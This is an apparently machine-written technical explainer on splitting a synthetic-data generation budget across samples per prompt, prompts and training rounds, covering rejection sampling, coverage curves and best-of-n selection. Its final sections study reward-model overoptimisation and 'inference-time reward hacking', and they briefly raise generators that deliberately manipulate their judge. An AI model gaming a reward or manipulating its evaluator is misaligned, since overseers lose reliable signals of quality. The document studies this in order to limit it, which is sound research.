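# How to divide a synthetic-data budget between samples per prompt, number of prompts and training rounds

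## The generation budget and the three ways to spend it

Synthetic data is training material produced by a machine learning model rather than a person. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, often make it in a loop. The model answers a large set of questions, a check filters out the bad answers, and the developers train the model on the rest. The improved model then writes the next batch. Every answer takes computing power, which is limited, so the developers have to decide whether the next million answers should be further attempts at the same questions, answers to new questions, or part of another round of the loop.

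### One turn of the loop

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, ran the loop once on GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school math word problems with 7,473 for training and a separate set for testing. They started with LLaMA-7B, a model from Meta with about seven billion weights, or adjustable numbers. They fine-tuned it (trained it further on a narrower set of examples) using human-written solutions to the training problems. It then solved 35.9% of the test problems.

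They then had this model write 100 solutions to every training problem, with enough randomness that the attempts differed. A program removed solutions with a wrong final answer or incorrect arithmetic, leaving an average of 53.3 per problem. Many of these were the same calculation in different words, so the researchers kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, which left an average of 5.25. They fine-tuned the original LLaMA-7B on these solutions and the human ones, and the resulting model solved 41.7% of the test problems.

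A prompt is the text the model receives, here a word problem. A sample is one complete answer, which the model writes in tokens (words or pieces of words). The judge determines which samples to keep. Here it is an answer key and a calculator, and in other projects it is a program's tests, a reward model (a network trained to score answers) or a second language model. Rejection sampling means generating several answers and training only on those the judge accepts. A round is one full cycle of generating, selecting and training.

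### What a budget pays for

If every round uses P prompts and the model writes n samples for each, then T rounds consume

C = P × n × T

samples. C is the generation budget. Yuan and colleagues spent 7,473 × 100 × 1, or 747,300. With C fixed, doubling any one factor means halving the product of the other two. More samples per prompt raise the chance of finding a correct answer to a given problem, and add different correct answers, though with diminishing returns. More prompts bring variety. More rounds mean that a better model writes the later samples.

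Counting in samples leaves things out, of course. A fuller bill for one round is

P × n × (tokens per sample × price per token + judging cost per sample) + K × training cost per kept sample + fixed costs,

where K is the number of samples that survive selection.

The length of each sample can matter as much as the number of samples. At 300 tokens per solution, 1.2 million samples total 360 million tokens. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a project that trained Cantonese reasoning models, the larger model averaged about 3,700 tokens per answer in its main reinforcement-learning stage. At that length, 1.2 million samples total 4.4 billion tokens. A few answers in that stage reached the 16,384-token limit and took up most of the clock time, because the rest of the batch had to wait for them.

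Judging can take almost no time. In an earlier stage of the same project, computing the rewards took about eleven seconds (0.003 hours) in total over 150 training steps. But a language model used as a judge has to read every candidate and is often larger than the model that wrote them, so Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, that evaluation can take as much compute as generation or more. A fixed compute budget may then produce only half as many samples as the compute needed for generation alone would suggest.

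The training term is harder to measure because its size relative to generation depends on the unit. Yuan and colleagues report that generating 100 solutions per problem with a 7-billion-weight model took 10 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor), while training a model of the same size on a larger pool of solutions, collected from several models, took 9. Yet the training used about twice as many arithmetic operations as the generation. The hours are similar because a model generates tokens one at a time, which uses the hardware inefficiently, whereas training processes a finished answer all at once. For a 70-billion-weight model, they report about 4,500 GPU-hours for generation and 1,200 for training.

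Every model update adds a fixed delay, however few samples it uses. In the early stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, restarting the generation software and sending it the new weights took 15% of the smaller model's time. This overhead is a reason not to split the budget across very many small updates.

Researchers still usually count samples, for decent reasons. In *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026), generation time grew roughly in proportion to the number of samples and took up at least half of the total training time for a small model. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a large experimental study of budget allocation, counted samples rather than tokens because nobody can reliably forecast how long a model's answers will become during training. Converting the results to tokens afterwards gave similar allocation rules. Sample counts work best for comparing splits within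 one project and are a poor guide across projects whose answers differ tenfold in length.

### One budget, divided three ways

Suppose the budget is 1,200,000 samples and, to keep the arithmetic simple, the untrained model has a 10% chance of solving any prompt on any attempt. The last two columns describe only the first round.

| Split (P × n × T) | Samples per round | Correct samples | Prompts with at least one correct sample |
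|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 × 4 × 3 | 400,000 | 40,000 | about 34,400 |
| 10,000 × 40 × 3 | 400,000 | 40,000 | about 9,850 |
| 10,000 × 4 × 30 | 40,000 | 4,000 | about 3,440 |

Going from the first split to the second leaves the number of correct samples unchanged but concentrates them on fewer prompts. With four attempts per prompt, the model solves 34% of its prompts at least once (1 − 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.34), and most of those prompts yield a single correct solution. With forty attempts per prompt, it has a tenth as many prompts but solves 98.5% of them, with an average of four correct solutions each. Which split is better depends on whether the model learns more from a new problem or from a second solution to an old one, which can't be determined from these figures alone.

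The third split keeps four attempts per prompt but runs thirty rounds. The original model generates only a thirtieth of all the samples, compared with a third in the other two splits, and if training works, the success rate rises with each round. However, each update uses far fewer correct answers.

The final model may also be trained only on the last round's data. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, went back to the original model in every round and trained it on that round's answers alone, to avoid overfitting, which is learning the training examples at the expense of performance on new ones. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, did the same and found that it hurt performance only slightly on the target task and helped a good deal on other tasks. Under this method, each improved model is used only to generate the next data set. In the third split, the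 final model would be trained on data from the last 40,000 samples, and all earlier samples would serve only to improve the model that generates that data. A developer who pools the data from all rounds has more to train on, but much of it comes from weaker models.

### Generated, kept and reused

The number of samples generated differs from the number used in training, and published figures for "the size of the synthetic data set" can mean either. In the LLaMA-7B case, 747,300 samples were generated, about 398,000 were correct and about 39,000 distinct solutions remained, roughly one for every nineteen generated. *Spend Wisely* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a theoretical and experimental study of how large each round should be, assigns one cost to each sample generated and another to each sample kept. In its loop, the developer fixes the number to keep, and the model generates samples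 until the judge has accepted that many. Getting 10,000 accepted answers takes about 20,000 samples when the judge accepts half, and about 200,000 when it accepts one in twenty. A plan stated in kept samples therefore requires less generation as the model improves, and far more when the prompts get harder.

Developers also choose which answers to keep. Best-of-n keeps only the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, which is how Singh and colleagues describe RAFT, a method published in 2023. Another rule keeps every answer the judge accepts. Suppose the model solves one problem in 90 of 100 attempts and another in only two. If the developer keeps every accepted answer, the training set gets 90 answers for the easy problem and two for the hard one. With best-of-n, it gets one for each. If every answer to a problem is wrong, best-of-n still keeps one unless the developer sets a minimum score,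 while the other rule keeps none.

An answer key scores all correct answers equally, so extra samples make the best-of-n winner more likely to be correct but don't otherwise improve it. If the judge gives graded scores instead, the winner's score keeps rising with n, whether or not the answer is better. Keeping only the best sample also produces much less training data from the same generation budget than keeping every correct one, so the right n for one rule may not be right for the other. Yuan and colleagues used a rule between these two, keeping one correct solution per distinct calculation. When they kept all the correct solutions instead, accuracy was similar and training took much longer.

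Approaches also differ in how often the model changes. In the cases so far, which are offline, the developer generates a large batch with a frozen model, filters it, trains on it, and repeats this a few times. In online reinforcement learning, the model changes after every small batch, and the updated model generates the next one. Singh and colleagues preferred a few offline rounds because constantly switching between generation and training takes a lot of compute for very large models. According to the survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), developers have to generate new samples after each update, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can reuse the same fixed data. In the main stage of *CantoneseLLM v2*, generation took up 80.8% of a typical step for the smaller model and 86.6% for the larger one.

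The budget identity survives the change of form. Cheng and colleagues write it with the number of update steps, M, in place of the number of rounds, and with P as the prompts in a single step. An offline developer might spend 1,200,000 samples in three rounds of 400,000. Steps of 64 prompts with 8 samples each would stretch the same budget over about 2,340 updates. (Papers on reinforcement learning call the samples rollouts, and n the group size.)

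Rejection sampling discards wrong answers, while GRPO, the reinforcement-learning method in most of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, also uses them for training. GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group, and the update makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely. If a group's answers are all right or all wrong, there are no differences to learn from, so with GRPO n also affects how many prompts provide a training signal.

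The identity contains no term for the prompt bank, D, which is the full set of different prompts a developer owns. Cheng and colleagues varied the prompts per step from 32 to 1,024 and, separately, trained on banks of between 500 and 6,000 problems. At 32 prompts per step, 1,000 steps draw 32,000 prompts from the bank. Each problem comes up about five times in a bank of 6,000 and 64 times in a bank of 500. The two runs have the same P, n and M, and use the same generation budget if their answers are equally long, but the second gives the model much more opportunity to memorise. "More prompts" can mean a bigger batch from the same bank or a bigger bank, and only a bigger bank adds new problems. In an experiment on addition, Zelikman and colleagues drew 10,000 problems per round from a bank of 50,000.

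### From expert iteration to an open problem

The loop was used on board games before it was used on language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) introduced it as expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and used it to train a program to play Hex. A slow "expert", a search program that simulated thousands of continuations before each move, chose moves in many positions. A fast "apprentice", a neural network, learned to imitate those choices and then guided the expert's next search. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero, published the same year, used a similar cycle.

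Anthony and colleagues attributed the speed of learning to how far the expert is ahead of the apprentice and how much of that lead the apprentice learns. For language models, drawing many samples and keeping the correct ones replaces the search, so n affects the lead, and the number and variety of prompts affect how much of it carries over to new problems. They also faced the allocation question, with most of their running time going into creating the expert's data. In one version, they saved all earlier data so that they could request fewer new moves per round and update the apprentice more often.

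Zelikman and colleagues applied the idea to written reasoning in 2022, using an answer key in place of the search and acknowledging expert iteration as an inspiration. The basic form of their method took only the model's most probable answer to each problem and repeated this over many rounds. On GSM8K they ran 36 rounds on 7,473 problems, or roughly 269,000 samples. A year later, Yuan and colleagues divided their budget in nearly the opposite way, generating 747,300 samples for the same problems in one round. Comparing the two accuracies shows little about which division is better, because Zelikman and colleagues used GPT-J, a much weaker model that reached only 10.1% on the test problems. Singh and colleagues then combined several samples per problem with several rounds.

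None of these projects set out to find the best split, and for years most developers chose one by habit or by what their hardware allowed. Yang, Xerri and colleagues first posted their survey in March 2026 and added a discussion of budgets in a later revision. They point out that each round repeats all the generating, judging and training, while the gain per round typically shrinks. They list as an open problem how to divide a fixed budget across sampling, evaluation and training rounds, and when to stop.

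## What more samples on the same prompt add

If the judge accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one, we can calculate the value of another sample on the same prompt. The calculation differs between answers that are either right or wrong and answers that vary in quality.

### Right-or-wrong answers

Let p be the chance that one sample solves a given prompt. If the samples are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one correct answer is

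1 − (1 − p)^n.

Averaging this over a set of prompts gives coverage, the share of prompts for which at least one of n samples is correct. Many papers call coverage pass@k, where k is the number of samples.

After n samples, another one helps only if the first n all failed and it succeeds. If each sample succeeds independently with probability p, the next one raises the chance of at least one success by p(1 − p)^n, which is 1 − p times what the previous sample added. At p = 0.1, the first sample adds 10 percentage points, the eleventh about 3.5 and the fifty-first about 0.05.

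A developer could also keep sampling until the first success. If each sample succeeds with probability p, the expected number of samples, E, satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the developer always draws one sample and starts over if it fails. So E = 1/p. A prompt with p = 0.1 needs ten samples on average, but a 95% chance of at least one success requires 29.

For a given n, the marginal value is highest at p = 1/(n + 1). The hundredth sample therefore helps most on prompts that the model solves about once in a hundred attempts. It adds almost nothing on prompts that the model solves half the time, because an earlier sample almost certainly solved them, and very little on prompts that the model solves once in a million attempts.

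### Easy and hard prompts together

A real prompt bank mixes easy and hard prompts, which changes the shape of the curve. In this example, the bank has equal numbers of five kinds of prompt, and the columns give coverage after 1 to 10,000 samples per prompt.

| Success rate per sample | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 50% | 99.9% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 10 | 10% | 65% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
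| 1 in 100 | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% | 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% | 63% |
| Average | 12% | 35% | 55% | 75% | 93% |

Each kind of prompt saturates quickly once n passes 1/p. The average across kinds still rises by roughly 20 points with every tenfold increase in n, because each increase saturates one kind of prompt and begins to produce gains on the next. Progress therefore looks steady on a logarithmic axis, but the gain per sample drops by about a factor of ten at each step.

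Plugging the average success rate into the formula greatly overestimates coverage here. With p = 12.2%, the formula predicts that ten samples will solve 73% of prompts, but they solve 35%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives the general result that the formula is an upper bound on coverage when successes are correlated. They are correlated in this bank because one success is evidence that the prompt is easy, which makes further successes more likely. The average success rate also underestimates the number of samples needed for a first correct answer. It suggests eight per prompt, but the average is about 2,200, and the hardest fifth of the prompts accounts for 90% of those samples.

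### Measured coverage curves

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured such curves on five tasks in *Large Language Monkeys*. Their best-known result is for SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real GitHub issues from software projects. In each attempt, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an openly available model, spent a whole session searching and editing the project's code, and the project's own tests then checked the change. The model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each and 56% at least once in 250 independent attempts. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. The tests gave inconsistent results for 11.3% of the issues, but excluding those issues made little difference.

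The other four tasks were two sets of math word problems, formal proofs and competitive programming, with up to 10,000 samples per problem. With more samples, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, went from 0.02% to 7.1% on the programming problems. Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH, a set of problems harder than GSM8K. Some of that 57% may be luck, since only the final answer had to match. However, Brown and colleagues read 105 correct GSM8K solutions from a much stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and found the reasoning valid in over 90% of them. More samples didn't help the Pythia models on the programming problems, where all of them scored zero even after 10,000 attempts at each problem.

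Most of the curves roughly followed c ≈ exp(ak^b), where c is coverage, k is the number of samples, and a and b are fitted negative numbers. So −ln c, which is close to the unsolved share when coverage is high, falls as a power of k. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, pointed out that this is odd, because the failure rate on any single problem should fall exponentially, which is much faster. They reanalysed the data for the Pythia models on 128 MATH problems and found that the failure rate did fall exponentially on each problem, while the average followed a power law.

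They attribute this to the mix of problem difficulties. After n samples, the unsolved problems are roughly those with a success rate below 1/n. If the share of problems with a success rate below x is proportional to x^α for small x, the unsolved share falls roughly as n^−α. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the link holds in both directions, so a power law in the average implies that success rates near zero are distributed in this way. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) explains that if hardly any problems have success rates near zero, the unsolved share falls faster than any power of n. *DecompRL* (2026) interprets the same curves differently. If a problem's difficulty is the logarithm of the number of attempts it needs, the fitted formula corresponds to a distribution that arises when each problem has several separate obstacles and its difficulty is that of the worst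 one.

With exponent α, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/α) times as many samples. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, estimated α at 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, so each halving there takes about eight times as many samples. They also reanalysed the SWE-bench Lite attempts, using the 266 issues with consistent tests, and got α = 0.12, which means about 320 times as many samples per halving. This fits the original result, in which 250 attempts cut the unsolved share from 84% to 44%. If the trend held, the next halving, to 22%, would take roughly 80,000 attempts per issue. Meir and colleagues also show that when α is below 1, the average number of attempts to a first success is infinite, so a developer who insists on solving every prompt can use up any budget on a few of them.

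The value of extra samples from the same model can vary greatly between prompt banks. In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) examined the 10,000 attempts per problem that Brown and colleagues released for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. On GSM8K, the model's success rate was above 20% on every released problem but one, which it solved in 13 of 10,000 attempts. After a couple of dozen samples per problem, further attempts helped almost only with that one. On the programming set, all 870,000 samples for 87 of the 140 problems were marked wrong, though faulty tests may have rejected some correct answers. Coverage approaches 100% only if every problem's success rate is above zero, and 10,000 failures on a problem are consistent with a rate of either zero or one in a hundred thousand.

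A small pilot run can only partly show a developer which situation applies. Singh and Singh prove that n samples per problem determine coverage up to n samples but generally not beyond, no matter how many problems one tests. For Llama-3-70B-Instruct on MATH, results from 16 samples per problem left the share of problems still unsolved after 1,000 samples uncertain by a factor of more than 2,600. For one of the four combinations of model and task they examined, the factor was only 1.5. With 64 samples per problem, the uncertainty on MATH shrank to about 3%. A pilot run with 16 samples is thus a poor basis for deciding whether to draw 1,000, unless one assumes a particular shape for the distribution of difficulty.

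A model can also use extra tokens on a prompt to criticise and rewrite its first answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared this with repeated sampling at equal token counts, on 150 questions from each of two math benchmarks and with models of 1.5 to 7 billion weights. With no answer key to select the winner, repeated sampling took the most common final answer. Going from 1 to 16 samples raised the largest model's accuracy from 67.9% to 74.4% on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. Three cycles of criticism and rewriting gave 66.7%, against 73.0% for repeated sampling with the same number of tokens. Across 36 comparisons, no other method reliably beat repeated sampling, and in ten the other method was reliably worse. The study gives no reason to replace independent attempts with self-criticism, though its models are small and it could easily miss differences under five points.

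### Graded answers

Essays, explanations and summaries are rarely just right or wrong. Suppose that the judge scores each answer's quality without error, that quality is normally distributed across samples, and that the developer keeps the best of n answers. The second column of the table gives the expected quality of the kept answer, in standard deviations above the model's average answer.

| n | Expected best | Chance of beating one fresh sample | KL divergence, ln n − (n − 1)/n |
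|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 80% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 94% | 1.84 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 99% | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 99.9% | 5.91 |

The expected best of n samples grows roughly as √(2 ln n), although this formula overstates it at these sizes (3.03 instead of 2.51 at n = 100). Going from 4 samples to 16 adds about 0.74 standard deviations. The next gain of about that size takes 84 more samples, and the one after that takes another 900. The size of a standard deviation depends on the prompt. If the model writes nearly the same answer every time, even the best of 1,000 is barely better than the first. Real quality scores also may not follow a bell curve, and if they have a maximum, the gains stop there.

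The third column doesn't depend on the bell curve. If we draw n + 1 samples and set one aside as the fresh one, each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best, so the best of the other n beats the fresh one with probability n/(n + 1). Ties lower this probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, prove that n/(n + 1) is an upper bound when a tie counts as half a win.

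KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, here the selected answers from the model's ordinary ones. To derive the formula, give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's answers that it beats. Ordinary samples are spread evenly over the ranks, while the best of n has density nu^(n−1). The divergence is the average of ln(nu^(n−1)) over the winners. Since the average of ln u over the winners is −1/n, the result is

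ln n − (n − 1)/n.

This formula is exact if ties never occur, which strictly requires a continuous range of answers. Beirami and colleagues showed that it is only an upper bound for a model with a finite number of possible answers, although several earlier papers had treated it as exact for language models. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, so the bound is close when every answer is improbable. Long answers usually meet this condition, but short ones often don't. For a prompt with two equally likely answers, one better than the other, the formula grows without limit as n increases, but the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69, because selection can do no more than pick the better answer every time. The chance of beating a fresh sample, counting a tie as half a win, stops at 75%, since half of the fresh samples are just as good.

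With an imperfect judge, the gains can stop much sooner or reverse. Brown and colleagues found that two common ways of picking an answer, reward models and majority votes, levelled off at around 100 samples. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that best-of-n with a flawed reward model can get worse when n is too large.

### What training gets out of the extra samples

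Coverage counts a prompt as solved after one correct answer, but a developer building a training set may want several. How much the model can learn from a correct answer depends partly on how unusual that answer is for the model. A result by Beirami and colleagues implies that if the developer keeps a random correct answer, the KL divergence from the model's ordinary answers is ln(1/p), where p is the probability that the model answers the prompt correctly. The divergence is 0.11 for a prompt the model solves 90% of the time and 4.6 for one it solves 1% of the time, so the correct answers to the easy prompt are close to what the model would have written anyway.

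A second correct answer adds less if it repeats the first, so the number of distinct correct solutions is a better measure than the number of correct answers. The coverage formula also applies to distinct solutions. If the model writes solution j with probability q_j, the expected number of distinct correct solutions after n samples is the sum of 1 − (1 − q_j)^n over all the correct solutions. Suppose a model solves a problem in one way half of the time, in a second way 5% of the time and in a third way 0.5% of the time. On average, ten samples contain 5.6 correct answers but only 1.4 distinct ones, and a hundred samples contain 56 and 2.4.

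Yuan and colleagues also varied the number of samples per problem and the model size in their 2023 experiment on GSM8K. The table gives the average number of distinct solutions per problem for their smallest and largest models. Solutions count as distinct if their lists of equations differ.

| Samples per problem | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-33B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.17 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 1.16 |
| 12 | 2.20 | 1.46 |
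| 25 | 2.93 | 1.77 |
| 50 | 3.94 | 2.19 |
| 100 | 5.25 | 2.78 |

The counts evidently include the human-written solution, since one sample can't otherwise yield 1.17 solutions. For the smaller model, each extra sample between 1 and 3 added about 0.14 distinct solutions, and each one between 50 and 100 added about 0.03. By then only about one correct answer in twenty was new. Accuracy gains shrank in a similar way. Training on the results of three samples per problem gave about two percentage points more than training on the human solutions alone, and a hundred samples gave LLaMA-7B just under six, so about a third of the gain came from the first three samples.

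Even these counts must overstate the number of different ideas per problem, because they treat solutions as different when one adds 3 + 4 and the other 4 + 3. Yuan and colleagues defend this on the grounds that a model has to learn that the order doesn't matter.

A high success rate does not ensure that training on the samples will help. The larger model, LLaMA-33B, got 88.7 of its 100 samples right, compared with 53.3 for LLaMA-7B, but had about half as many distinct solutions. Training on these solutions left its accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.6% before and 54.5% after. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because earlier training on the human solutions to these problems had made it hard for the model to generate different ones. Raising the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, from 0.7 to 1.0 reduced correct answers to 82.4 but increased distinct solutions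 to 4.77.

Pooling samples from different models helped more than drawing extra samples from one. Taking 100 samples per problem from each of four models with 7 or 13 billion weights gave 12.84 distinct solutions per problem. In the single-model data, each doubling beyond about 12 samples raised the count by about a third, so 400 samples from LLaMA-7B alone would have given about nine. LLaMA-7B solved 49.3% of the test problems after training on solutions pooled from several models, compared with 41.7% after training on its own samples.

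Training on selected samples is a form of distillation, teaching a model to produce directly what a process that used more compute produced. It recovers only part of the gain from repeated sampling. Before this training, a majority vote over 100 samples raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy to 48.7%, almost 13 points above its single-answer accuracy. Training on its own samples raised single-answer accuracy by less than six points, a little under half the gain from voting. For the three other models with 7 or 13 billion weights, the share was between about 40% and 50%. Training on the pooled data took LLaMA-7B slightly past the vote's accuracy, so the vote isn't a strict upper limit.

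Some of the remaining value may lie in the wrong answers, which plain rejection sampling discards. Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, built training examples that contain selected wrong attempts, each followed by a prompt to reflect, and end with a correct solution. They included more failed attempts when the errors on a problem were frequent and varied. Models trained this way consistently did better on several math benchmarks than models trained by plain rejection sampling, especially on hard problems. Failed samples on a hard prompt can therefore be useful even though they add nothing to coverage, but the method still needs a correct solution to finish each example.

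## How judge errors limit the useful number of samples

When the judge is imperfect, an extra sample can make the selected answer worse, because it is another chance to draw an answer that the judge overrates. With a perfect judge, it could only improve the selected answer or leave its quality unchanged. Researchers call the judge's score the proxy reward, and they call the quality it should reflect the true reward. Overoptimisation means selecting so strongly on the proxy reward that the true reward stops rising or starts to fall.

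### Errors that waste samples and errors that do damage

If the judge's errors are purely random, drawing more samples still improves the selected answer on average, but by less than with a perfect judge. Suppose the judge's score is the answer's quality plus independent noise, and both quality and noise are normally distributed. Selecting the highest-scoring answer then raises expected quality by ρ times as much as a perfect judge would, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. If noise and quality have equal variance, ρ is about 0.71. The answer selected from 100 samples is then on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean instead of 2.51, a result a perfect judge would achieve with about 16 samples.

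Adding samples lowers answer quality only if the judge's errors cluster among its highest scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the example of answer length. If longer answers are always better in the judge's training data, the judge may learn to reward length itself. Selecting from more samples then favours longer answers, even when the extra length no longer improves them.

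Even rare errors of this kind limit the useful number of samples. Suppose a judge ranks answers perfectly, except that the top 1% of its ranking consists of worthless answers. Let an answer's quality equal its rank u, from 0 to 1, or zero if u is above 0.99. If the judge picks the highest-ranked of n samples, the winner's rank has density nu^(n−1), so its expected quality is n/(n + 1) × 0.99^(n+1). That is 0.49 for a single sample. It peaks at 0.81 for nine or ten samples and falls to 0.36 for a hundred, which is worse than taking a single sample. If the worthless answers make up only 0.1% of the ranking, the peak moves to 31 samples. The best n is roughly one over the square root of the worthless answers' share, so making these errors a hundred times rarer allows about ten times as many samples.

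### A measured rise and fall

Measuring the decline takes far more ratings than researchers can afford to collect from people, so Gao and colleagues used a model instead. They defined the true reward as the score from a "gold" judge, a reward model with 6 billion weights. A language model with 1.2 billion weights answered a broad range of instructions, and the gold judge marked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers trained smaller proxy judges, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on these labels. They then had each proxy pick the best of n answers and recorded the gold score of its choice.

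On average, the gold score rose with n and then fell. It closely followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the model's average answer, d is the square root of the KL divergence for best-of-n, and α and β are constants fitted for each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then ran a test up to n = 60,000, which matched its predictions.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, so the gain peaks at d* = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). The corresponding number of samples, n, satisfies ln n − (n − 1)/n = (d*)². A peak at d* = 1.5 corresponds to about 25 samples, one at d* = 2 to about 147, and one at d* = 2.5 to about 1,400. A modest improvement in the judge can therefore greatly increase the useful number of samples.

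A developer shouldn't necessarily draw all those samples. Under the law, the share of the peak gain at any d is 1 − (d/d* − 1)².

| n | d | Share of peak gain if d* = 1.5 | Share of peak gain if d* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 78% | 64% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 99% | 90% |
| 25 | 1.50 | 100% | 94% |
| 100 | 1.90 | 93% | 99.8% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 61% | 95% |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 17% | 81% |

The curve is so flat near its peak that most of the last samples add little. If d* is 2, going from 25 samples to 147 takes nearly six times as many samples but adds only 6% of the peak gain. A developer who doesn't know d* also risks little by choosing a small n. Sixteen samples give at least 90% of the peak gain in both columns, while a thousand may give less than two-thirds of it.

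With larger proxies, the gold score peaked later and higher, and both constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More training comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, every proxy was barely better than chance. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference, whereas using four times as many different comparisons helped substantially. When Gao and colleagues replaced the 1.2-billion-weight generator with one of 6 billion weights, the gain from selection was smaller, and the gold score peaked at almost the same d. They tried only two generators, but the result gives no reason to raise n merely because the generator has improved.

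The averages hide erratic results on single prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing from ten samples picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. From 100 samples, it picked a description of a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes that damage passing vehicles, with a gold score of 0.55.

The main weakness of the design is that the gold judge is right by definition, even about the pothole answer, where most people would prefer the sponge. The gold judge and the proxies belong to the same family of models, GPT-3, and may share mistakes, which the experiment would count as quality. With human raters, the decline would therefore probably begin earlier. The experiment also doesn't test generators capable of deliberately manipulating their judge, and Gao and colleagues caution that their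 law may not hold in that case. A value of d* doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, for which they fitted a different formula and found that the same gain takes a much larger KL divergence.

### What the best n depends on

A fitted curve doesn't explain why a judge's errors do more damage at large n. Huang and colleagues, who had proved that best-of-n can get worse, also bounded how much. They assume that the judge's scores are close to the true rewards on the model's ordinary answers, with a root-mean-square error of ε. Let r measure how rare good answers are. If the goal is to match a random correct answer, for instance, r is 1/p, where p is the model's success rate. With rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, best-of-n falls short of the goal by at most

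r/n + ε√n.

The r/n term shrinks because a larger set of samples is more likely to include a good answer. The ε√n term grows because best-of-n selection can make an answer up to n times as likely as it is in a single sample. If the judge's errors are all on rare answers, its mean squared error can reach nε² on the selected answers, compared with ε² on answers sampled without selection. The sum of the two terms is smallest when n is proportional to (r/ε)^(2/3). By this formula, reducing the judge's error to an eighth raises the best number of samples about fourfold.

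Huang and colleagues also proved that no number of samples makes best-of-n match the best possible method in every case, and they designed an alternative that does. It sets a threshold and selects each answer with a probability proportional to the amount by which its score exceeds the threshold. This limits how much a very high score can raise an answer's chance of being selected, so extra samples can't push the result below a guaranteed level. In a test on GSM8K with 8,192 samples and the weakest of four judges, best-of-n was 5.6% less accurate than the model's ordinary answers, while the alternative was 0.9% more accurate. With the strongest judge, best-of-n did slightly better, gaining 13.1% while the alternative gained 12.4%. The comparison favoured the alternative because the researchers tuned its setting but kept the number of samples fixed, and many of the differences weren't statistically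 significant.

One of those researchers later co-wrote a defense of best-of-n, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026). The paper measures success by win rate, the chance that the selected answer beats an ordinary one, and the judge's error by e, the chance that it misorders two ordinary answers. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method can be, up to a logarithmic factor. This doesn't contradict Huang and colleagues' result, because their worst cases rely on rare answers with extreme rewards, which can change the average reward a lot but hardly affect the win rate. For training data, win rate seems a reasonable measure when the answers are explanations or summaries. It is a poor one when a few terrible examples could do disproportionate harm, because it counts a terrible answer the same as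 one that loses narrowly.

In this analysis, the worst-case damage from judge errors still grows roughly as n × e, where n is the number of samples per prompt and e is the fraction of pairs the judge misorders. A judge that misorders one pair in ten therefore has no useful guarantee beyond a handful of samples. Real judges can remain useful at much larger n, so the bound is more useful for understanding the trade-off than for choosing n.

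Sriraman and Block's remedy is to draw N samples and pick one at random from the top 1/M of them, so that M sets the strength of selection and N can grow without harm. With 100 samples and M = 25, the developer picks at random from the four highest-scoring answers. A developer building a training set could keep all four, since their average quality is the same as that of a random pick among them. Beyond 25 samples per prompt, extra samples would then add training examples of the same quality instead of making selection stricter.

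If the developer can get some true scores, perhaps from people or a more expensive judge, they can estimate the best n directly. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call the point after which the true reward falls the hacking threshold. Let q(u) be the average true reward of answers at rank u in the judge's ordering. The expected true reward of best-of-n is the integral of q(u)nu^(n−1) over all ranks, and it peaks where its derivative with respect to n is zero:

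∫ q(u)(1 + n ln u)u^(n−1) du = 0.

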